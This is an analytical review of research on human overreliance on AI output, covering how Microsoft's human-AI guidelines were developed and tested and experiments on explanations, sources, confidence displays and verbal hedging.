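Faas and colleagues found a good deal of overlap between their own considerations and the three companies' guidelines, which all promote an understanding of the AI, some autonomy for the user, and feedback. They say their considerations go further in three ways. First, they cover people who supervise an automated task, whereas existing guidelines recommend leaving stimulating tasks to people and having AI assist. Second, they address people's relationships with colleagues and with those affected by the decisions, which existing guidelines largely neglect. Third, existing guidelines recommend adapting the AI to its user's habits, but the workshop participants changed the controls in order to change their own habits.

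Overreliance itself isn't on that list, and the researchers are mainly interested in what makes oversight motivating and meaningful, but the third difference is still relevant to it. Some participants removed the "Accept" button for individual tests from their designs because they wanted to keep overseeing separate from grading, and with the button they kept going back to approving papers one by one. They replaced it with tools for choosing what to look at, such as sorting by the AI's certainty or picking out students who had just missed the pass mark. These tools focus limited checking where a mistake would do the most harm, an idea that Google's advice on high stakes mentions only briefly. The risk is that, without the button, any mark nobody looks at stands, and sorting by certainty puts the AI's confident mistakes at the bottom of the list. Faas and colleagues did not test whether people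 catch more errors with these designs.

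## Why can a usability test of a guideline miss overreliance?

Researchers can detect overreliance only by recording whether people accept wrong outputs. Neither of Microsoft's two large studies of its 18 guidelines did this. In the first, designers judged whether the guidelines were relevant and clear. In the second, members of the public rated descriptions of products that followed or broke the guidelines. A guideline could do well in both studies and still lead people to accept more errors.

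This section focuses on Microsoft because, when Wright and colleagues compared the three companies in 2020, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

### How 168 recommendations became 18

Amershi and colleagues collected 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and research papers. Three of the researchers sorted these into 35 concepts, then cut the list to 20 by removing any that seemed too vague to design for, too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. For example, "establish that the bot is not human" was too specific, and "display output effectively" applied to any software.

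Dropping "build trust" probably did no harm, since a product team that followed it literally would have tried to raise trust whether or not the product deserved it. The next cuts matter more. Eleven members of the research team looked for applications and violations of the 20 draft guidelines in 13 AI products and features, such as email filters and photo organisers. After finding few applications of the two guidelines on taking control and falling back to a human, they merged both into G10.

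Counting applications shows what products already do. If hardly any product in 2018 told people when to take over, the advice might have been redundant, or the industry might have been neglecting it. In the next phase, when many products violated a guideline, as with G11 on explanations, the team took the second view and called the guideline relevant but not yet widely implemented. The two items on taking control might have survived if the team had judged them the same way.

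Meanwhile, the team split one draft guideline, "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal", into G7, G8 and G9. They had decided that no guideline should contain a conjunction, so that designers could tell whether an interface followed it. The change was only one of form, but the final list has three rules about making the AI quick to operate and none about when a person should take over from it.

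The team wanted only advice that evaluators could observe in an interface, so they also dropped "be especially conservative in the beginning" and Eric Horvitz's principle of inferring the ideal action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainties, which came from his 1999 paper on software that shares control with its user. A product that followed Horvitz's principle would wait for the person when acting on a wrong guess would have serious consequences. This is one of the better ideas for limiting the harm from wrong output, but the weighing happens in the model, so an evaluator can't check it by looking at the screen. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that designers and model developers work on such principles together.

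### What 49 practitioners established

For the main study, the team recruited 49 people with at least a year's experience in human–computer interaction through mailing lists at a large software company. Each participant checked one AI feature of a popular product they knew for applications and violations of every guideline. The researchers expected this to take about an hour. The study covered 20 products, two in each of ten categories.

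The practitioners produced 785 usable responses. They judged 313 to be applications of a guideline, 277 to be violations and 89 to be somewhere in between. In the other 106, they judged that the guideline did not apply to the product. This is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant, because practitioners found examples of almost every guideline in almost every product category. One exception was G10, for which nobody found an example in the two social networks.

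The study also tested how clear the guidelines were. In 56 cases, participants mistook one guideline for another, so the team reworded nine guidelines and showed both versions to 11 more experts, who preferred the new wording for eight. Five of the 11 still had some difficulty distinguishing G1 (what a system can do) from G2 (how well it can do it). If experts confuse the two, a product team could easily list features and believe it had told people about the system's mistakes.

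### Why inspection cannot measure overreliance

Both of these rounds were adapted from heuristic evaluation, which usability specialists value because two or three experienced evaluators can find many of an interface's faults in an afternoon without recruiting any users. It works well for faults visible on the screen, such as a missing button. But overreliance happens when a person accepts a wrong answer, so an evaluator can inspect every part of the screen and not see it.

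If a feature is wrong 5% of the time, an evaluator who tries it ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one error. An evaluator who sees an error but believes it has nothing to report. The Microsoft study paid participants extra for screenshots of their examples, but they couldn't knowingly capture errors they hadn't noticed. Evaluators also usually can't tell when a system is uncertain, let alone when it should be. One participant said that G10 was hard to assess without spending a long time with the product and getting some guidance about its inner workings.

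Two products can also pass the same inspection and have very different rates of overreliance. For example, two programs that summarise contracts might each have a dismiss button, an edit box and a notice that summaries may contain mistakes. One displays each claim beside the clause it came from, and its readers catch 12 of 20 wrong claims. With the other, readers have to search the contract themselves, and they catch two. The overreliance rates are 40% and 90%, but both programs would get full marks on a checklist based on G2, G8 and G9.

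A usability test may also be too short to reveal overreliance. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human AI Systems* argues that cognitive overreliance develops through repeated interaction, not from single outputs. Someone who has had 50 good answers from a product may well check the next one less carefully than an evaluator who started using it that morning.

The Microsoft study tested the guidelines themselves, which was reasonable because a guideline that designers can't understand won't help anyone. But Amershi and colleagues also recommend the list for evaluating products, and a team that uses it this way can conclude that a product follows good practice without learning how many of the product's errors users accept.

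### What the factorial surveys measured

Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested the guidelines with ordinary users in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Two of the four researchers, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Saleema Amershi, had helped write the guidelines. The team ran a separate survey for each guideline, using short written scenarios about fictional office software. Every participant read about two products, one that applied the guideline and one that violated it. For G8, one presentation program had a button to dismiss its design suggestions and the other did not.

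The researchers also varied how well the AI worked. Half the participants read that both products "sometimes made mistakes, but most of the time worked well", while the other half read that the products only "sometimes" worked well. This is a 2 × 2 factorial design, which combines two levels of each of two factors, in this case whether the product follows the guideline and how well the AI performs.

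After each scenario, participants rated 13 items on seven-point scales:

| Category | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Feelings | Feeling in control, productive, secure, inadequate, uncertain |
| Trust | Trust, reliability, suspicion, expectation of harm |
| Perceived quality | Usefulness, performance, intention to use, willingness to recommend |

Participants then chose the product they would rather use and explained why. No item could have measured whether they could detect an error, because they never saw AI output to accept or reject.

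Li and colleagues collected 1,300 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They discarded two of the 18 surveys, and 1,043 people in the other 16 passed the attention checks. Of these, 87% preferred the product that applied the guideline. That share ranged from 61% for G4, on showing contextually relevant information, to 98% for G11.

One of the two discarded surveys was for G2, the guideline most likely to protect people from overreliance. The product that applied G2 introduced its suggestions with "Here are designs you might like", while the other product used "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 couldn't tell the two apart, and another 20 noticed the different wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. The experiment failed, so it can't show whether G2 works,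 but it suggests that people learn almost nothing about errors from a little hedging. A participant in the earlier Microsoft study, however, had given nearly the same hedged phrase as a good application of G2.

The results on trust are more troubling than they appear from the 87% figure. Both scenarios in each pair described the AI's performance with the same sentence, so the product that followed the guideline was no more accurate than the other. People still rated it as performing better. The dismiss button hides suggestions without improving them, but its effect on perceived performance was 0.16, measured by generalised eta-squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the guideline accounts for. Li and colleagues call anything from 0.13 to 0.26 a medium effect.

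Some of the added trust was reasonable. People trusted a product more if they could edit its slide layouts (an effect of 0.20), and one of them explained that this let users fix the software's mistakes. A product whose errors are easy to repair is safer to use, at least for errors that people notice. The result for G11 is harder to defend. People were told only that an explanation was available and never saw one, but their trust rose by a medium amount (0.14). The rise was slightly larger when the AI performed worse, though the difference was too small to count as substantial by the researchers' standard. Li and colleagues call the finding concerning and warn that people might trust a system because an explanation exists, even an uninformative one. Yet elsewhere they list G11 among the guidelines whose application the results support "without reservations".

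A few written comments address reliance more directly than the ratings do. In the survey on social norms, one person preferred a blunt writing assistant because its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". In the survey on global controls, another preferred an email program that offered less control, saying they would expect it to fail and would watch it more closely. This wariness would count against the product on the rating scales, although it may be what a designer should want if the product makes mistakes.

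The researchers acknowledge that reading a scenario cannot replace using a product over time, and that one sentence about mistakes did not convey the experience of using an AI that performs badly. They also cite earlier studies in which attitudes measured with such scenarios predicted behaviour. That is a fair defence of the method for studying choices, such as whether to adopt a product, but not for studying whether people catch errors, because people can't report in advance which mistakes they will fail to notice.

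### A test with wrong answers in it

Li and colleagues chose written scenarios partly because working AI prototypes are expensive to build and test. But three years earlier, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reported an experiment that used a simulated AI with planted errors, run on the same website for the same pay of about $5 a person. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The simulated AI recommended an answer each time and was wrong in a quarter of the cases. The task took ten minutes on average.

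The 65 people in the main group saw explanations that were either photographs of similar meals or lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists, although most preferred and trusted the lists more. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly in these cases had agreed with the AI, and the overreliance rates were 37% and 52%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs, so a team that looked only at average performance would also have missed the difference in overreliance.

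The choice of task also affected the result. In a parallel experiment, 183 people saw the same meals and were told the true fat content, but had to predict the AI's answer. Researchers often use this kind of task to test whether people understand a system. Participants preferred the photographs, and the two designs led to equally accurate predictions. A team that relied on this task would have missed the 15-percentage-point difference between the designs in how often people accepted wrong answers.

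Buçinca and colleagues then had 11 people do the original decision task in person while thinking aloud, a standard method in usability testing. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task but not in the online decision task. The researchers suspect that talking through their decisions made people think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud is itself a cognitive forcing function, and users may be more careful in a usability test that includes it than they will be when using the product. The evidence is thin, because the sample was tiny and consisted mostly of graduate students, who may differ from paid online workers in other ways. Still, it would be prudent to measure how often users accept the AI's errors while working silently, and to ask for their commentary afterwards.

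This kind of experiment is easy to run when an AI gives yes-or-no answers about food, but harder when it drafts a report. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic tasks take time and money. But for many of the 18 guidelines, the Microsoft team could have kept its factorial design and replaced the descriptions with about two dozen AI outputs, some of them wrong.

### The case against effortless design

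Critics of usability work complain more broadly that designers treat effort as a defect to remove. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made an early version of this complaint in talks in the mid-1990s. He objected to the ideal of "seamless" technology and called for systems with "beautiful seams". A seam is a place where people notice the limits of a technology or the joins between its parts, such as the corner of a house where the Wi-Fi drops out. Chalmers and MacColl pointed out in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* that seams such as uncertain sensor readings may be unavoidable, and that people can make good use of them if designers leave them visible.

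Later writers applied the idea to AI. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) warns that hiding the seams makes a system easy to use but can lead to "uncritical AI acceptance". *Sensible AI* (2022) says that effortless design can lead people to reason automatically and use an output without deliberating enough. The paper suggests that a system that shows a doctor a predicted diagnosis could also prompt the doctor to look at similar patients with a different diagnosis. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) proposes designing explanations to make people reflect instead of accept.

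These arguments are plausible, and the doctor's prompt would give a doctor something definite to check. But the design method in *Explainable AI Reloaded* has the same weakness as Microsoft's studies, because it collects informed opinions about what would help without counting errors to test them. Participants choose which seams to reveal and tag the user goals that each could support.

Seamful design can coexist with usability. *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022) quotes Inman and Ribes's contrast between seamless design, which emphasises clarity, simplicity, ease of use and consistency, and seamful design, which reveals complexity and ambiguity and lets people adapt a system to their own purposes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that Inman and Ribes did not see the two as rivals, because no system reveals everything. A designer always has to choose which limits to show. For example, Google's running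 app notes that its suggested route ignores street lights, which reveals one limit in an otherwise smooth product.

### The "zero-friction" critique and its numbers

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a much harsher version of this argument in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*. They argue that commercial AI follows a dogma of "zero-friction" design. In their view, fluent, finished answers feel true because they are easy to read, so people stop thinking before they have checked anything. They propose having several AI agents disagree in front of the user, who must then judge between them, and they present the benefits as hypotheses for others to test.

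The evidence given for this diagnosis includes a count of research papers. In the sample, 67.3% of the 2026 papers on AI and human–computer interaction favoured frictionless use. The share that defended human judgment fell from 19.1% in 2025 to 13.1% in early 2026, while 19.6% aimed to make AI agents more autonomous.

To get these figures, Xu and colleagues took about 8,000 titles and abstracts from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. A language model assigned each paper a probability for three descriptions: making systems efficient and seamless and reducing user effort; making machines more autonomous; or preserving human thinking and preventing automation bias. The model had no "none of these" option. The researchers kept only papers for which one description scored at least 0.7, which left 1,223, or 15.3%. The 67.3% is therefore a share of the papers that clearly fitted a category,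 although the paper calls it a share of "the field". If the researchers kept the same proportion of papers from 2026 as from the whole sample, the model labelled only about a tenth of that year's papers as clearly frictionless.

Xu and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of two experts on 200 of the retained papers. The experts, working separately, agreed on 75%. The model matched their final, agreed labels on 87%, but labelling every paper as frictionless would have matched 79%, because that was the category's share of the sample. The model correctly labelled only 15 of the 29 papers on machine autonomy and put 12 of the other 14 under frictionless use. Its reported 84.6% success rate with papers defending human judgment appears to come from finding 11 of 13.

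Most of the papers probably do fit the frictionless label despite these problems, since the experts also applied it to most of the sample. The evidence for a trend is much weaker. If the 1,223 papers were spread evenly over the four years, each year would have about 300, and the fall from 19.1% to 13.1% would be a difference of about 18 papers. The 2026 data also end on 9 March.

The first category, "reducing user effort," covers tools that spare people the trouble of thinking as well as tools that make an answer quicker to check. The contract program that displays each claim beside its clause helps readers catch more errors, but a paper about it could easily be counted as frictionless because the program also saves them effort. In any case, abstracts describe what researchers hope to achieve, not how products behave or how many wrong answers people accept.

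Xu and colleagues also use a standard that differs from appropriate reliance. They would count a frictionless, one-click acceptance as a failure even when the output is right. By that standard, someone who sees at a glance that an arithmetic result is correct and accepts it has failed. This may make sense if the aim is to keep people practised at reasoning, but it is a poor measure of whether they can tell good output from bad. Xu and colleagues are more moderate about where to apply their remedy. They accept that low effort suits low-stakes searches, and they would prohibit artificial debate where a delay could be fatal.

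### What defenders of usability can reply

The ISO definition of usability already covers accuracy, so critics who treat usability as excluding it are misrepresenting it, and testing for overreliance doesn't require a new theory of design. A usability team could add wrong outputs to its next study and report how many people accept them. In practice, though, a usability study may not measure accuracy. Li and colleagues measured how productive people felt and how well they thought the product performed. People who accept a wrong output without noticing may still give high ratings on both, so a study that measures only perceptions can miss overreliance.

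Amershi and colleagues can point to their caveat about high-risk fields in reply. They tested the guidelines on consumer products, so it would be unfair to expect the guidelines to prevent overreliance among surgeons. They also cite research by Andrea Bunt and colleagues suggesting that explanations may matter less in low-stakes products like these.

The risk depends on the task as much as on the product. Li and colleagues chose office software as a medium-stakes category, and 93% of their participants agreed that the stakes were medium. But the same word processor can suggest a synonym in a birthday message or rewrite the liability clause of a contract, and the designers of its AI feature don't know which document the user has open. Specialised guidelines help when a company knows it is building for a hospital or a bank. Designers of general-purpose tools will use the general guidelines,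 so those most need to be tested with wrong AI answers.

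## Do explanations, confidence displays and sources reduce overreliance?

Explanations usually make people accept more AI output, whether or not it is right. They reduce overreliance when they help people spot errors quickly, but most don't do this. Confidence displays and links to sources have mixed effects, because they prompt some people to check an answer and reassure others who never check.

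### Why explanations lost their reputation

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in each of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with its help. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people with the AI's help scored about 75%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, their scores rise if they accept more of its output, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong.

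Bansal's team therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews of each kind and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for LSAT questions it was a short argument written by a person. About 100 people in each group completed the task.

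The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's choice. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A beer review had only two possible answers, so these changes mean people agreed with the AI more often in both cases, which reduced underreliance and increased overreliance.

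Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's choice improved participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these particular errors themselves. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have come to discount the AI's advice.

The team also tested an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low and only for its top answer otherwise. People agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions were no more accurate. This may be because most of the low-confidence recommendations were right. For each kind of review, the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence included seven of the AI's eight errors, but the other 18 were correct. Low confidence can help people decide which recommendations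 to check, but they still need a way to identify the wrong ones.

### The cost of checking an answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the expected benefit, though not always consciously. If judging an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. The researchers think most earlier experiments used tasks like this. For example, guessing the calories in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as adding them up from an AI's list of ingredients.

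A simple formula shows the trade-off. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check of a wrong output leads to the right answer, V the value of a right answer, and C the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

e × d × V > C

A good explanation lowers C or raises d. An explanation that only makes the answer sound more plausible does neither. It also lowers the person's estimate of e, so they have less reason to check.

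The team tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the error.

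The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no reliable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Following the path is much quicker than searching for the exit in a large maze, but it saves little work in a small one, which is easy to solve anyway. Overall accuracy also rose in the large mazes, so the errors people caught outnumbered any right answers they wrongly rejected.

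In another experiment, the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People overrelied as much as they did with no explanation, presumably because tracing the directions took too much effort. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors much more obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

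In an experiment with 114 people, a 50-cent bonus for each correct large maze also reduced overreliance compared with a one-cent bonus. To see why, suppose that one suggestion in five is wrong and that checking always finds the right exit. Checking is then worth an average of 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earn 0.2 cents in less than a second and 10 cents in half a minute.

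By the same calculation, overreliance becomes harder to prevent as AI improves. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, a check has to take a twentieth as much effort to be equally worthwhile. Accepting every answer may then be sensible for a restaurant tip, but not for a drug dose, where V is much larger.

Vasconcelos and colleagues say they deliberately used perfect explanations, which always had a visible fault when the answer was wrong. Real AI systems often give a coherent argument for a wrong answer. The experiments therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not that the explanations in today's products do.

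### Explanations that prove something

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They list 29 experimental results and check whether people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. Five of the results involved explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed this gain. Only three of the other 24 did, and people in those studies also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

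The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, and there were only five successes. The argument is more convincing for the examples behind it.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can show why the AI gave that answer without showing whether it is right. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But when an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader can see why it made that choice and still has to read to the end to discover that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

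Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on what people ask. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out, but not that it leads to the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld suggest that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit to verify that. For some decisions, no explanation can make verification possible. A judge can't check today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year, however clearly a program lists the factors behind its prediction.

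Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person's best choice is to follow the AI, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance in the rare case when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. This is a fairer way to judge the person, but a designer still needs to know how many errors get through.

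### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots explain most of their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons for the answer but may not reflect how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations and links to sources on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot also answered each question and was wrong half the time. It gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

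| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy when half the answers are right | Projected accuracy when 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

The last column is a projection that assumes people would still accept right and wrong answers at the same rates if the chatbot were more accurate.

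Compared with the answer alone, explanations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, as in Bansal's experiment. Sources reduced both. Sources alone led to the most accurate decisions in this experiment, but if users kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, sources with an explanation would do better once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. A team that considered only the accuracy of users' decisions would then choose the combination, and its users would accept 77% of wrong answers instead of 68%.

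The overreliance rates are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Many participants would probably have given the same wrong answers without the chatbot, so the figures overstate its influence.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. This fits the verification-cost account, because a contradiction gives the reader something to check with simple arithmetic. But the contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed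 to the lower acceptance rate.

Some models also generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether these traces help people who can't solve a problem themselves. High school graduates judged whether an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard engineering entrance exam were right. Half the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

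Palod's team report the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is different from the overreliance rate. The overreliance rates below follow from their other figures.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53% | 39% |
| Full reasoning trace | 55% | 24% |
| Summary of the trace | 52% | 35% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 32% |

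The traces and one-sided arguments mostly made people say "correct" more often. Arguments for and against were the only display to reduce both rates by more than a point or two. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement in overreliance amounts to six or seven answers and could easily be chance. In Bansal's experiment, showing people arguments for two answers did not make them more accurate than showing confidence alone. Two-sided explanations are promising for problems people can't check, but they need a larger test.

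### How a source can reassure people who never open it

A link to a source can reduce overreliance if people open it and find the error, or if the prospect of a check makes them think harder. It can also increase overreliance if people take the link as a sign that someone has already checked the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened one every time they could.

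Participants accepted 63% of wrong answers when they opened a source, 76% when they left an available source closed, and about 80% when there was no source. They also rejected fewer right answers when they opened a source (18%) than when they left it closed (25%). But people who opened a source spent an average of about two minutes on a question, twice as long as those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open a source, so some of the difference may be because those who did were more careful people.

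People who opened a source still accepted nearly two-thirds of wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link may lead to a long page that the reader has to search, so it saves much less effort in checking than a quotation of the relevant sentence would. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when the chatbot was wrong. Adding links to a bare answer raised their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

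Other experiments show that even useless citations can raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. People trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, but trusted them less when they checked the citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) similarly reports that links raised trust in a large, representative US sample, even when the links were incorrect or made up.

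Neither finding shows that citations increase overreliance, since both studies measured trust, and Kim's participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they had links. The difference probably comes from the quality of the sources and how many people read them. Bad links reassure readers without giving them the help that people get from using good ones.

The type of question also matters. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for AI answers based on retrieved documents. Naming the source raised trust more than any other kind, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective.

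People probably don't read most references in everyday use. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction scores were mostly above 4.0, even for chatbots with less accurate references, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

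A usability test might not reveal overreliance either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants opened sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but the result adds to the evidence that people check more carefully when they think aloud.

Readers who do open a cited source may find that it is poor. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Expert reviewers flagged at least one cited source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The answers were fluent and on topic, so readers had no hint to look more closely. If an unreliable page contains the same error as the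 answer, opening it will make the reader more certain of the error.

### Expressing doubt in words

People respond strongly to how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

- "I'm not sure, maybe it's": 4%
- "I'm fairly sure it's": 68%
- "I am certain it's": 96%

This sensitivity is less useful because models can sound confident when they are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time, averaged across languages. The paper combined reliance rates like this one with how often models were confidently wrong to estimate the risk that someone would rely on such an error. The risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models outperform both, but people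 are likely to respond to their confident wording in much the same way.

Hedging can reduce overreliance even when it carries no information about which answers are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, with or without a simulated AI search engine that was wrong on half of them. For two of the groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers. The phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

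People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers only 35% of the time, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 48% of wrong answers with a hedge and 56% of those without one. They rejected 11% of right answers with a hedge and 8% of those without one. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but raised rejection of right ones from 5% to 17%.

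Overall accuracy was 64% without hedges, 68% with impersonal ones and 73% with first-person ones, and only the last improvement was statistically significant. The first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful even with answers that didn't contain one.

Because the hedges were random, participants can't have used them to tell which answers to reject. The hedges more likely worked by prompting people to check, since participants were free to search the web. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In an app with no way to check, the same hedge might only make people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

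First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges). A team that chose a version by this measure would reject the one that led to better decisions.

### Displaying doubt in numbers and highlights

A score for a whole answer can't show which of its claims is doubtful. Villavicencio's team tested whether more detail about uncertainty would help, using 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI again got wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

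None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Since half the answers were wrong and accuracy didn't reliably improve, people probably accepted about as many extra wrong answers as right ones. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. They seem to have relied on the model's description of its own uncertainty instead of checking the answers.

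*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, suggests how highlighting doubtful passages might increase overreliance. People may reasonably assume that the unhighlighted passages have been checked. Methods that look for disagreement between a model's repeated answers are also weakest on the most dangerous errors, because a model that repeats the same false claim every time appears certain.

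Highlighting uncertain words doesn't always increase acceptance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared it with two other remedies, a permanent disclaimer and advice that left out the direct answer. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people worked on LSAT questions or estimated numbers from images. Highlighting reduced overreliance, but it slowed people down and did not improve appropriate reliance overall. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance without significantly slowing people down. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI.

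In *Human Trust in AI Search*, highlighting made people less willing to trust and share an answer whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Such a display might reduce overreliance only by increasing underreliance. It isn't yet clear why shaded words increased agreement in one experiment and caution in others. The tasks and designs differed, and Villavicencio's team estimated uncertainty differently for each display, so they can't attribute the results to the level of detail alone.

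Even well-calibrated confidence scores may not help people tell a right answer from a wrong one with a similar score. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which, for this reason, confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

### Which guidelines the evidence supports

Microsoft's guideline G11, on explanations, has the weakest support as a remedy for overreliance. To help people catch factual errors, an explanation has to contain something they can check with less effort than doing the task themselves. In a contract summary, this could be the relevant clause shown beside each claim. A paragraph on why the summary is right would probably make people accept more mistakes.

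Google's advice to tell people what data a system lacks, as with the running app and the street lights, fits well with the idea that people overrely less on AI when its output takes less effort to check. But none of these experiments tested such a warning, so they support the advice only indirectly.

Google's suggestion to prompt a check when confidence is low and the stakes are high has better evidence, provided people have a practical way to check. The random hedges worked in a setting where people could search the web. A prompt tied to real uncertainty should do better, because people would be checking the answers most likely to be wrong.

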